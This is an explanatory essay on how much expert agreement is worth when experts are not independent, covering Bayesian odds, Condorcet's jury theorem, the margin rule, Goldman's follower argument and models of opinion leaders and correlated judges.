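# How much expert agreement is worth when experts are not independent

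## What a second opinion adds

People who cannot check a claim themselves usually take expert agreement as a reason to believe it, and wide agreement as a better reason than narrow agreement. How much better depends on how the experts came to agree. Agreement among ten doctors is stronger evidence if all ten examined the patient than if one examined her and the other nine read his note. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and political scientists have studied the size of that difference, mostly with one simple kind of model. Several judges, each with some chance of being right, give their verdicts, and an onlooker who sees the verdicts but not the truth decides what to believe. A judge here is anyone or anything whose verdict serves as evidence, such as a juror, a witness, a forecaster, a laboratory test or a computer model. The models began with juries but apply just as well to medical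 second opinions, economic forecasts and surveys that ask researchers how dangerous AI will become.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning, to borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), has 7 chances in 12. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes very short:

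odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds. For a positive medical test, the ratio is the share of sick patients who test positive divided by the share of healthy patients who test positive.

Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable if the claim was improbable enough to begin with. The same entry gives an example with real mortality figures. Of about 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, some 2.4 million died during the year, so the odds that a randomly chosen person from this group died are about 1 to 114. Learning that the person was 75 or older raises those odds. About 57% of the people who died were that old, against 5.6% of those who lived, which makes a likelihood ratio of about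 10. The odds become roughly 1 to 11, a probability of 8%.

Suppose the evidence is the verdict of a judge who answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. This 70% is the judge's competence, p. The judge says yes with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, so a yes multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 7/3. A second yes, from an equally competent and independent judge, multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, for a combined factor of 49/9. Five such judges who all say yes multiply the odds by 16,807/243, or about 69.

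| Agreeing independent judges (p = 0.7) | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, from a start of 50% | Probability of the claim, from a start of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 5.4 | 84% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 12.7 | 93% | 11% |
| 4 | 29.6 | 97% | 23% |
| 5 | 69.2 | 99% | 41% |

Each judge's opinion multiplies the odds by the same amount, but how much it changes the probability depends on a person's starting estimate. If they start undecided, most of the change comes from the first two opinions, but if they start at 1%, the fifth opinion adds the most percentage points.

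### Independent given the truth

The multiplication rests on an assumption. Once the first judge has said yes, the second yes is worth this ratio:

P(second says yes, given that the claim is true and the first said yes) ÷ P(second says yes, given that the claim is false and the first said yes)

If the first verdict does not change either probability, the ratio is still 7/3. This is called conditional independence, which means that once the truth is fixed, knowing one judge's verdict does not help predict another's. If the second judge simply repeats the first, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing.

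Most real cases lie between full independence and complete dependence. Suppose the second judge is also right 70% of the time overall but tends to make mistakes on the same questions as the first. When he says yes, she agrees 85% of the time if he is right and 65% of the time if he is wrong. Her yes then multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by 85/65, or about 1.3, whereas an independent judge's yes would multiply them by 2.3. Together, the two verdicts take someone who started at 50% to 75%, rather than 84%. Most of the loss comes from the 65%, so the value of a second opinion depends largely on how likely the second judge is to disagree when the first is wrong.

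Conditional independence is easily confused with verdicts being unrelated overall. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes the two and explains why competent judges' verdicts are typically related overall. Competent jurors tend to agree because they respond to the same fact. When one says "guilty", the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so the next competent juror is more likely to say "guilty" too.

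If two conditionally independent judges are each right with probability p = 0.7, they are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so they agree on 58% of questions. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the probability that they disagree as 2p(1−p), which is 42% here. At p = 0.9 they agree 82% of the time, so frequent agreement does not prove that a panel's judges are dependent.

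Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous on only about 17% of questions, so a panel of such judges that never splits probably lacks independence. But the questions may have been easy, or the judges may differ greatly in skill, and Sasahara and colleagues recommend adjusting for both before treating missing dissent as a sign of dependence.

Keeping the judges apart does not guarantee conditional independence either. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who never speak to each other but who all view defendants more favorably on sunny days. Even when the defendant is known to be innocent, one juror's vote of "innocent" is evidence that the day is sunny, which makes it more likely that the next juror will also vote "innocent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to infer that votes are statistically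 independent because they did not influence each other. The resulting correlation is usually positive, since whatever misled one judge probably misled others as well.

### Only the margin counts

Panels often split, and for equally competent, conditionally independent judges there is an exact rule for what a split is worth. Let h judges say yes and k say no. If the claim is true, that pattern of votes has probability p^h × (1−p)^k. If the claim is false, every yes is an error and every no is correct, and the probability is (1−p)^h × p^k. Dividing one by the other gives

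likelihood ratio = (p/(1−p))^(h−k)

Each no cancels one yes. Only the margin, d = h − k, survives, and for an onlooker who started at even odds the probability that the majority is right is

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^d)

If each judge is right with probability p = 0.7, an 8 to 6 split gives the majority a 1/(1 + (3/7)²) = 0.845 probability of being right. A panel of two judges who agree gives the same figure, because its margin is also 2 and the other twelve verdicts in the larger panel cancel out.

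In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, the philosopher List (2004) traces the formula to the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Condorcet's version fixed the onlooker's starting probability at one half, and List lets it vary. He compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The second vote is stronger evidence (at p = 0.7, about five times stronger) because its margin is 14 rather than 12, even though unanimity looks far more convincing than a 50.7% majority.

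A rule that requires a fixed proportion of votes, such as two-thirds, corresponds to no particular level of certainty unless the jury's size is also specified. In one of List's cases, each juror has a 60% chance of being right, the defendant's prior probability of guilt is 1 in 1,000, and the court wants to be 99% sure before it convicts. Guilty votes must then outnumber not-guilty votes by at least 29. A jury of 29 would have to be unanimous, whereas a jury of 600 could convict by 315 votes to 285.

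The reliability of a particular verdict also depends on the margin, so it can differ from the panel's overall reliability. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that the majority among 14 independent judges, each right with probability 0.7, is right 93.8% of the time if a coin settles ties. When the vote is known to be 8 to 6, the figure falls to 84.5%. Anyone who relies on the panel's overall record and ignores the count will be overconfident after a close vote.

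The margin result follows from its premises, but it is hard to believe. Suppose 100 experts, each with a competence of 0.7, split 55 to 45. The margin is 10, the likelihood ratio is nearly 4,800, and an onlooker who started undecided should be more than 99.9% sure that the 55 are right. Hardly anyone would bet at those odds, and they would be right to refuse. A hundred such experts judging independently should split somewhere near 70 to 30, so a 55 to 45 vote is a sign that one of the premises is false.

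The margin rule may go wrong by assuming that the onlooker knows how competent the judges are. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, compare a vote of 10 to 0 with a vote of 56 to 44. The margin rule favours the larger jury because its majority is 12 votes rather than 10. But a 10 to 0 vote is hard to reconcile with a competence below about 0.79, and a 56 to 44 vote with one above about 0.61. In their model, the onlooker starts with no idea where between 0.5 and 1 the competence lies, and learns about it from the votes. The majority is then more likely to be right in the smaller jury, with a probability of 99.95% compared with about 88% in the larger one. Romeijn and Atkinson admit that a small jury's unanimity might also come from "mindless groupthink", which their model leaves out.

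List himself relaxes a different premise, that judges are equally good at recognising both answers. Suppose jurors vote "guilty" for 60% of guilty defendants and only 10% of innocent ones. A "guilty" vote then multiplies the odds of guilt by 6, while an "innocent" vote multiplies them by only 4/9. Two opposed votes no longer cancel, but together raise the odds of guilt by a factor of about 2.7. A divided panel of these jurors therefore implies higher odds of guilt than a smaller unanimous one with the same margin. If jurors instead misjudge innocent defendants more often than guilty ones, the divided panel implies lower odds.

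### Where dependence comes from

Both amendments keep the assumption of conditional independence, which is the one most open to doubt among real experts. That assumption can fail in four ways.

Suppose three neighbours recommend the same plumber, but two of them have never hired him and are passing on what the third told them. That is one recommendation, however many people repeat it. Dietrich and Spiekermann make the general point that if most people blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. The philosopher Alvin Goldman based a well-known argument about counting experts on followers of this kind.

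A second opinion may not reveal an error in evidence that both experts rely on. For example, two doctors in different cities read the same laboratory report and both diagnose anaemia, but the laboratory had swapped two blood samples. Neither doctor influenced the other or reasoned badly. A third doctor would have made the same diagnosis from that report, so testing a new blood sample would help the patient more than asking another doctor.

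**Shared priors or training.** Two mechanics who trained in the same garage hear a rumble from a car, and both suspect a wheel bearing because that was nearly always the cause there. They may have each inspected the car alone and carefully, but they started from the same expectation and used the same rules of thumb, so both are likely to miss a fault they never encountered at that garage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems lists shared concepts, methods and hypotheses among the common causes of votes. Sasahara and colleagues see a counterpart in AI models, where how often two models disagree partly reflects their shared training data.

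Opinions can agree because of how the people giving them were selected. Suppose a builder gives a customer phone numbers for three former clients, and all three praise his work. They are honest, have never met, and hired him for different jobs. Their praise is still weak evidence that he is good, because a bad builder with thirty former clients could probably also have found three happy ones. Praise from the list is close to certain whether the builder is good or bad, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Asking the three clients how they formed their opinions would not reveal the problem, since each did so soundly. The customer has to ask how the builder chose them and what his other clients would have said.

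## Followers of one authority

The two neighbours who passed on a plumber's name added nothing to the recommendation, because they would have passed it on whether the plumber was good or bad. Goldman (2001) formalised this point in *Experts*. He considered a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other, cannot assess their arguments, and wonders whether to side with the one with whom more colleagues agree. A model by the philosophers Lehrer and Wagner implies that numbers do count, because each person whose opinion is better than a random guess should move the layperson a little further towards that opinion.

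Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, which makes them exactly as reliable as he is. If people are weighted by their reliability, each follower gets as much weight as the guru, and he could make his views more credible just by recruiting more followers.

### What a second believer contributes

Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim, and the layperson has already taken X's belief into account. Goldman measures what Y's belief adds with the same ratio he uses for any second opinion. This is the probability that Y believes the claim if X believes it and it is true, divided by the probability that Y believes the claim if X believes it and it is false.

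For a slavish follower the ratio is 1. Y's agreement can also be worthless when Y follows X only some of the time. Suppose a newspaper columnist takes up 40% of an economist's claims, choosing the liveliest. If lively claims are true as often as dull ones, the columnist takes up 40% of the economist's true claims and 40% of the false ones, so the ratio is 0.4/0.4, which is again 1. Goldman calls someone like this a non-discriminating reflector of X.

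Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to share X's belief when it is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may form the belief independently of X, as a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment does. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and agree after finding that the objections fail. Either way, Y could have rejected the claim even if X had wrongly accepted it.

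A small camp can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose a leader and 99 people who copy him say yes, three independent judges say no, and each of them is right 70% of the time. The hundred multiply the odds of yes by 7/3, and the three multiply the odds of no by 12.7, so someone who started undecided should favour no by more than 5 to 1. Goldman argues that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a layperson would still have no reason to side with the creationists. He assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders than biologists do. That is plausible, but much of his example depends on it, and a creationist could say the same about biologists.

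Often the layperson does not know how the experts reached their views. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that in such cases people may treat the experts as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. He was more willing to presume partial independence among scientists, since a layperson may expect them to criticise one another's views.

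### Half a follower

Most experts rely partly on others and partly on their own judgment. Suppose judge Y copies X on a random half of all questions and judges the rest independently, and both are right 70% of the time. If X is right, Y agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If X is wrong, Y agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. These rates are the same as for the judge who tended to err on the same questions as her colleague, so Y's agreement is again worth 0.85/0.65, or about 1.3.

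| Share of questions on which Y copies X | Y agrees when X is right | Y agrees when X is wrong | Factor from Y's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 30% | 2.33 |
| 25% | 77.5% | 47.5% | 1.63 |
| 50% | 85% | 65% | 1.31 |
| 75% | 92.5% | 82.5% | 1.12 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Even modest copying greatly reduces the value of agreement. If several experts each copy X half the time, and each decides separately when to copy, it takes slightly more than three of them to match one independent judge.

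Their dissent, however, is as informative as an independent judge's. If Y disagrees with X, he cannot have copied X on that question. The chance that he disagrees is 35% when X is wrong and 15% when X is right, a ratio of 7/3, which is the same as for an independent judge. So when members of a close-knit school split, an onlooker should give more weight to those who dissent than to those who go along, even if all of them are equally competent.

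### Choosing whom to follow

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that a non-independent opinion is always worthless. He argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are less convincing than they look. The argument is vulnerable where it takes for granted that one person follows another, because followers usually chose their leader and may have chosen well. According to the Danny Reviews summary of his later book, *What to Believe Now*, Coady weighs experts' lack of independence against the strength of their evaluations of one another.

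A follower who chooses her leader well can add evidence even if she has never thought about the claim. Suppose X is either a real expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a charlatan, who is right half the time, and the layperson thinks the two equally likely. On average X is right 70% of the time, so his yes multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 7/3, or about 2.3. Now suppose a follower simply repeats what X says, and that she would follow 80% of real experts but only 20% of charlatans. Learning that she follows X raises the probability that he is a real expert from 50% to 80%. His expected competence rises to 82%, so his yes and hers together multiply the odds by about 4.6.

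Goldman's formula gives the same answer. This follower is more likely to repeat X's belief when it is true, because true beliefs come more often from the kind of person she follows, so she is not a non-discriminating reflector. Coady's objection does not refute the formula, but it does show that someone's agreement isn't worthless just because she takes her opinion from somebody else.

A second follower who picks her experts separately and just as well raises the factor to about 7, but even a thousand such followers could not raise it above 9, the factor for a known expert's word. Their agreement can establish that X is a good expert, but a good expert still gets one claim in ten wrong. If the later followers joined because X already had a crowd around him, their agreement does not even establish that he is good. Coady uses the economics of information cascades, in which people copy those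 who went before them, to explain what he finds true in Goldman's principle. He ends with a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side.

Rumours work in a similar way. Goldman is right that hearing a rumour from a second, third and fourth person should not make it more credible if all of them accepted it uncritically. But people who hear a rumour can also choose not to repeat it. If listeners pass on 60% of true rumours and 40% of false ones, each person who repeats a rumour multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.5. The hearer would also need to know how many people heard the rumour and kept quiet, which she usually cannot find out.

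### Careful followers and parrots

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady in 2013, attacking the general principle that an opinion should carry no extra weight if it depends completely on one already counted. Philosophers who disagree about nearly everything else in this area accept that principle. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt find that leading philosophers endorse it whether they think a person should revise her opinion when an equally qualified colleague disagrees or think she may keep it.

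Alves and Posselt illustrate partial dependence with two experts who both come to accept a claim after reading the same new book in their field. Each uses her own training to assess the book, so a layperson who has heard the first expert still learns something from the second. The dispute is about experts whose beliefs rest entirely on another expert's.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* uses an exam to illustrate Lackey's argument, which is a dilemma. Chad takes his answer to a logic problem from Beth. If he checked her answer, or at least considered whether she is any good at logic, his agreement is evidence even though the answer came from her. If he copied it without any such care, he would have copied anyone, however incompetent, so he is not Beth's equal as a reasoner. On Lackey's view, that is why his opinion is worthless, and no separate principle about dependence is needed to explain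 it.

Barnett replies that this works only if being someone's equal means being equally rational. If it means being equally accurate, the parrot qualifies, since he always gives Beth's answers. Barnett also describes a case in which everybody is rational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people tell it from the way the birds strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either one. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker who knows all this should put the chance that it is female at 50%.

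The strut-watchers may never have met, and each may have discovered the method alone. But if they all apply it correctly, their agreement is worth no more than the judgment of one of them, because when the method fails for one it fails for all. It is hard to see how Lackey could account for this case without some principle of dependence. Since real people sometimes misapply methods, a second strut-watcher has some value as a check on the first one's mistakes, but is no help when a hen struts like a cock.

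### Checkers

An expert who relies on another's claim but checks it carefully can provide stronger evidence than an independent expert. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Finding those factors takes some work, but anyone who can multiply can check them. If a checker always confirms correct work and lets 10% of errors through, her confirmation multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by 1/0.1, or 10. An independent judge would have to be right 91% of the time to provide equally strong evidence. The agreement of a judge who is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds by only 2.33.

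This checker depends completely on the first person, in that she would have had nothing to say without his answer. If he is right 70% of the time, she confirms 73% of his answers, while an independent judge of equal competence would agree with 58% of them. Her agreement is still stronger evidence than the judge's, so frequent agreement is not always a sign of weak evidence.

A checker's value depends on the share of errors she catches. Barnett's version of Chad the careful copier catches half of them. If he also never rejects correct work, his agreement doubles the odds that the answer is right. If he appears to check but never changes an answer, his agreement adds no evidence.

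Two people who both produce answers can also be worth more than an independent pair if their strengths are complementary. Barnett takes two students who each get 5/6 of questions right. If one always copies the other, an answer they share is 83% likely to be right. If they are independent, the chance is 25/26, or 96%. But if their strengths are so complementary that they never both get the same question wrong, any yes-or-no answer they agree on is certain to be right. Barnett admits that this is unrealistic, but milder versions surely exist, and they are a reason to choose a second adviser who is good at what the first is bad at.

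### Agreement that was certain in advance

Barnett proposes that a second person's belief depends completely on a first person's if an onlooker could have been certain in advance that the second would reach it, given that the first did. The two beliefs together are then worth no more than the first alone. This account does not mention copying or causes, and it covers both the parrot and the strut-watchers.

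It also clarifies the case of a follower who chose his authority well. Suppose Chad copies Beth only if he judges her reliable. His agreement tells an onlooker who doesn't know his verdict that he judged her reliable. An onlooker who already knows this could be certain that Chad would agree, so his agreement adds no evidence. Because the certainty is about particular opinions, the same person can be dependent on one question and not on the next. In Barnett's example, Chad copies Beth's answer whenever she notes 90% confidence beside it, and works the problem out himself when she notes less.

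Agreement can be strong evidence even when it was very likely. Suppose two calculators each answer one yes-or-no question in a million incorrectly, and their errors are independent. If both are asked whether some long number is divisible by 7, they will agree with probability 99.9998%. Yet for someone who started undecided, the first calculator's answer leaves a one in a million chance of error, and a matching answer from the second cuts that to about one in a trillion.

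If both calculators have the same faulty chip and always fail together, their rate of agreement rises from 99.9998% to 100%, but the second adds no information because it repeats every error the first makes. With unrelated faults, the second is useful almost entirely because it would almost certainly disagree on the one question in a million that the first gets wrong.

So the better test is how likely the second judge was to agree if the first was wrong. Barnett proposes a similar test for partial dependence. If Beth persuades Chad with an argument, he says, an onlooker should ask how likely the argument was to persuade Chad if it was good, and how likely if it was bad.

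Another of his examples shows that both questions are necessary. Chad rolls a die, gives the opposite of Beth's answer if it shows a six, and copies her otherwise. He disagrees with her on a sixth of the questions she gets wrong and a sixth of those she gets right. The ratio is therefore 5/6 over 5/6, and his opinion adds nothing to hers, even though nobody could have predicted it with certainty. Knowing how often a second judge is expected to agree with the first one's errors is enough only if the second judge seldom rejects the first one's correct answers.

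Surprise does matter for a different quantity. Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, treats another person's stated confidence as data, to which an onlooker or a colleague can apply Bayes' rule. For practical use he adopts a simpler formula from the statisticians Genest and Schervish:

new confidence = old confidence + λ × (confidence the other person reports − confidence she was expected to report)

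Here λ stands for how much independent insight the other person has. Mulligan applies it to three professional gamblers with equally good records, who are all 80% confident that a horse called Judy's Lightning will win. Two of them go by how the horses look on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system. The first gambler expected the second to say 80%, so hearing it doesn't change her confidence. She expected the third to say something like 40%, because few horses are such strong favourites. With λ at 0.30, hearing the third say 80% raises her confidence to 0.8 + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4), or 92%.

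Easwaran and colleagues published a formula in 2016 that multiplies the two gamblers' odds together. It would take her to 94% whichever of her colleagues she spoke to. They recognised that it does not deal with dependence, and Mulligan thinks this makes it useless in practice, since he can hardly imagine two real advisers who are fully independent. His own 92% is only as reliable as the 0.30 and the 40%, which he picked for illustration. Still, it helps to keep the two apart. The bracket measures surprise and limits how many percentage points an opinion can add. Because confidence was already almost 100%, the second calculator adds less than one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, but it still makes an error a million times less likely.

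### Reports at second hand

All these examples assume that the onlooker hears every judge directly and knows how they are connected. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) ask what happens when she does not. They start with an easy case in which two friends, Alex and Jessie, both say there will be a storm tomorrow. Someone who thought a storm was 50% likely should raise that to 82% if the friends read different forecasts, but only to 76% if they read the same one.

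Then they add Danny, who has spoken to both friends and is the only one the onlooker hears. In their example, Danny says "storm" with probability 70% if both friends predicted one, 50% if they disagreed and 30% if neither did. His report is worth the same whether or not the friends shared a forecast. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian network, the standard probability diagram for such problems, cannot be used to work out what his report is worth. The friends' dependence makes a difference only if someone adjusts Danny's probabilities by hand to reflect it.

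The example does not quite support this. Danny's probabilities rise in equal steps, so the chance that he says "storm" depends only on the average number of storm predictions he hears, which a shared forecast does not change. If he said "storm" only when both friends did, his prediction would carry exactly the same weight as theirs, 82% or 76%, with no manual adjustment. But much of the worry remains, because the network describes how Danny responds to his friends, not how he ought to. An onlooker who does not know whether he has already discounted for the shared forecast cannot tell whether she should discount again. In real social networks, she seldom knows even who has spoken to whom.

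### Majorities among philosophers

Philosophers disagree about most of what they study, and some conclude that they should suspend judgement wherever equally qualified colleagues dissent. Thomas Grundmann and Thomas Kelly object that the number of dissenters matters. Kelly points out that if 50 people are each right 60% of the time and split 30 to 20, the majority is more than 98% likely to be right. This calculation uses the margin rule, which assumes independence. Jonathan Matheson and Brandon Carey reply that philosophers who went to the same school and had the same adviser will tend to vote alike, so their combined opinion deserves less weight.

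Neither side said how much less. Jaksland (2022), in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, tries to find out, with a formula that the political scientist Krishna Ladha published in 1992. It gives a minimum for the chance that a majority is right, whatever the pattern of dependence among its members. For a very large group the minimum is

(p − 0.5)² / (r − p² + (p − 0.5)²)

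where p is the members' average competence and r is the average probability that two members are both right. Jaksland concludes that when members are fairly competent and dependence is moderate, even this minimum is higher than the competence of the average member. He thinks this should encourage Grundmann and Kelly.

How encouraging this is depends on what counts as moderate. If each member is right 70% of the time, two independent members are both right on 49% of questions, and two who always agree are both right on 70%. The guaranteed chance of a correct majority exceeds 70% only if the average pair is both right on less than about 50.7% of questions, which is very near independence. If the average pair were as closely tied as X and his half-time follower, who are both right on 59.5% of questions, the guaranteed chance would fall to 28%. A real majority could do far better, since the formula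 allows for the most damaging pattern of dependence, which most groups will not have.

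## Majority votes when judges are correlated

A better estimate of a majority's worth than Ladha's minimum requires some idea of how its members depend on each other. Most models of this dependence start from a theorem about independent judges.

### Condorcet's theorem

The margin rule applies once the votes are in, but Condorcet also worked out how often a majority will be right over many questions. His 1785 theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the first and simplest jury theorem, assumes an odd number of independent judges who choose between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Each judge has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half. Under these conditions, a larger group is always more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority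 is right 75% of the time with 11 judges and 98% of the time with 101.

If judges vote independently and each is right with probability p above one half, the majority becomes nearly certain to be right as the group grows. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes in a large group is nearly always close to p. Among 101 judges with p = 0.6, about 61 usually vote correctly, give or take 5, so the majority is wrong only if the count falls short by about twice the usual deviation. Among 10,001 judges, about 6,001 vote correctly, give or take 49, so the count would have to fall short by about 20 times the usual deviation.

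A different argument shows why the group becomes more accurate each time two judges join. The newcomers can change the result only if the existing majority is ahead by a single vote and both of them vote against it. They correct a group that was wrong by one vote with probability p², and overturn one that was right by one vote with probability (1−p)². Being right by one vote is p/(1−p) times as likely as being wrong by one vote, so the overall ratio of corrections to new errors is p to 1−p, or 3 to 2 when p = 0.6. If p is below one half, each added pair makes the group less accurate, and a huge group is almost certain to be wrong.

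The assumption that judges are equally competent also matters. If a judge who is right 90% of the time decides by majority vote with two independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chance of a correct answer falls from 90% to 79%. In a handbook chapter on jury theorems, Dietrich and Spiekermann note that if the competence of new members falls towards one half quickly enough, the majority of a huge group can be no better than a coin toss, even though every member is right more than half the time.

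### One leader and many followers

Goldman's guru had followers who never disagreed with him, but in a model Boland, Proschan and Tong published in 1989, people follow only some of the time. An opinion leader, who could be a person, a newspaper or a well-known paper in the field, takes a view but does not vote. Each judge independently adopts the leader's verdict with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgment. The model assumes that the leader is exactly as competent as the judges. According to Karge's *Bridging Dependence* (2026), Goodin and Spiekermann later dropped this assumption and identified the amount of following at which Condorcet's conclusion fails.

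In a very large group the vote shares are practically fixed once the leader has spoken, which makes the threshold easy to find. If the leader is right, a share π + (1−π)p of the judges vote correctly, which is always more than half. If the leader is wrong, the only correct votes come from judges who ignored him and got the answer right themselves. Their share is (1−π)p, so the majority survives the leader's mistake only if

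(1−π)p > 1/2, or equivalently π < 1 − 1/(2p)

At p = 0.7 the threshold is about 0.29. Below it, the majority of a very large group is almost certainly right, even when the leader is wrong. Above it, the majority almost certainly sides with the leader, so a million judges are only as reliable as he is. The threshold is lower for less competent judges, falling to 0.17 at p = 0.6. Even judges who are always right when they decide for themselves cannot outvote a mistaken leader if more than half of them follow him.

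The table shows how reliable the majority is if the leader and the judges are all right 70% of the time.

| Probability of following (π) | Share of judges who are right when the leader is wrong | Reliability of the majority, 101 judges | Reliability of the majority, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 83% | 70% |
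| 0.5 | 35% | 70% | 70% |

At π = 0.3, adding judges eventually makes the majority less reliable. When the leader is wrong, 49% of judges vote correctly on average, and in a group of 101, chance often raises that share above half. In a group of 10,001, chance variation nearly averages out, so the majority's reliability falls to 71%.

Following a leader who is more accurate than the judges can make a small panel more accurate but a large one less accurate. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time when judging alone, but on half of all questions, chosen independently for each judge, follows a leader who is right 90% of the time. The majority of 11 judges is then right 90% of the time, compared with 75% without the leader. The majority of 101 judges is also right 90% of the time, but would be right 98% of the time without the leader.

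Statisticians usually describe dependence with a correlation rather than a probability of following, and Karge shows how to convert one into the other. If the leader and the judges are equally competent, the correlation between two judges' votes, given the truth, is

ρ = π²

The square appears because the leader links two votes only when both judges follow him, which happens with probability π × π. A judge who follows half the time therefore has a correlation of 0.5 with the leader but only 0.25 with another such judge. The threshold of 0.29 corresponds to a correlation between judges of 0.08. In this model, a correlation of 0.1 is enough to make a huge panel of judges who are each right 70% of the time no more reliable than one of them, though a researcher who found that correlation in a real panel would probably call it weak.

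If the leader's competence is q rather than p, the correlation becomes

ρ = π² × q(1−q) / (m(1−m)), where m = πq + (1−π)p

Here m is how often a judge is right overall, including when he follows the leader. With p = 0.7 and π = 0.5, a leader who is right 90% of the time produces a correlation of 0.14 instead of 0.25. A leader who is never wrong produces no correlation, however many judges follow him, because they never pick up an error from him. Judges can therefore defer a lot and still have a low correlation if the person they defer to is very accurate.

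Karge and colleagues had already extended the leader model to questions with more than two options and to judges of unequal competence. Suppose that, in the judges' own opinions, the correct option leads each rival by at least Δ on average. A very large group then still finds the right answer if π is below Δ/(1+Δ). With two options and p = 0.7, the lead is 0.4 and the threshold is again 0.29. For smaller groups, their formula gives a lower bound on the chance that the correct option wins. In Karge's example, 100 judges choose among five options with a lead of 0.3, follow a leader 10% of the time, and the leader is right half the time. The formula guarantees only a 48% chance that the correct option wins, though the true chance may be much higher.

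### When 65% for A means B

Above the threshold, a majority vote is no better than asking the leader, but the votes may still contain enough information to find the right answer. Suppose a very large group is choosing between A and B, which are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. The leader and the judges are each right 70% of the time, and each judge follows the leader with probability 0.5. There are four possible outcomes.

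| True answer | Leader's verdict | Share voting for A | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 85% | 35% |
| A | B | 35% | 15% |
| B | A | 65% | 15% |
| B | B | 15% | 35% |

Majority rule gives the right answer when the share voting for A is 85% or 15%, which happens 70% of the time. But because the four possible shares are all different, someone who knows how the group works can tell the right answer from the vote, including that it is B when 65% vote for A.

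A 65% share for A means that the leader chose A, and the half of the group that followed the leader contributed 50 of the 65 percentage points. The other half judged for themselves and contributed only 15 points, so they preferred B by 70% to 30%. Judges who are right 70% of the time would split that way if B were true. If A had been true, they would have contributed 35 points, and A's total would have been 85%.

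A larger vote for A is therefore not always stronger evidence for A. The correct conclusion is B when A's share is 15%, A at 35%, B at 65% and A again at 85%. With just 100 judges, an onlooker who applies Bayes' rule to the count is right about 99% of the time, while the majority is right only 70% of the time.

The onlooker has to be sure whether the group has a leader, though, because the same count supports opposite conclusions in the two cases. If the judges had been independent, each with a competence of 0.65, a 65% vote for A would have been overwhelming evidence that A was true. Someone who wrongly suspected a leader would then reject a correct majority.

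Knowing which option the leader favours helps the onlooker, but she also needs to know how much dissent to expect when he is right and when he is wrong. If he favours A, 15% of the judges will dissent if he is right and 35% if he is wrong. She could learn these rates from the group's votes on earlier questions whose answers are now known. Without such a record, it would be reckless to read a 65% vote for A as evidence for B. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter, Pivato has shown more generally that large groups can find the truth despite surprisingly strong dependence if they use a suitable voting rule.

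### How much correlation a majority can bear

Few real groups take their opinions from a single leader, so several authors have looked for more general conditions under which majorities are reliable. In 1992 Ladha found that Condorcet's conclusions hold if the average correlation is below a limit, which is stricter for larger groups. A year later he replaced independence with the weaker assumption that judges are interchangeable, so that swapping any two of them would not change the probability of any voting pattern. The majority is then still more accurate than a single judge, but its accuracy need not approach 100% as the group grows.

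Berg studied judges who vote in turn, where each judge's competence depends on all earlier votes. Early mistakes can then leave the group stuck on the wrong answer, which can also happen in social networks.

Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, allow judges to differ in competence and dependence. They prove that the probability of a correct majority approaches one as the group grows if two conditions hold. Average competence must not fall towards one half too fast, and once the group is large enough, the covariances between judges (correlations before scaling) must add up to zero or less. The second condition lets some judges err together if others tend to err on different questions. It is not necessary, since Peleg and Zamir also construct many groups whose average covariance stays positive and whose probability of a correct majority still approaches one.

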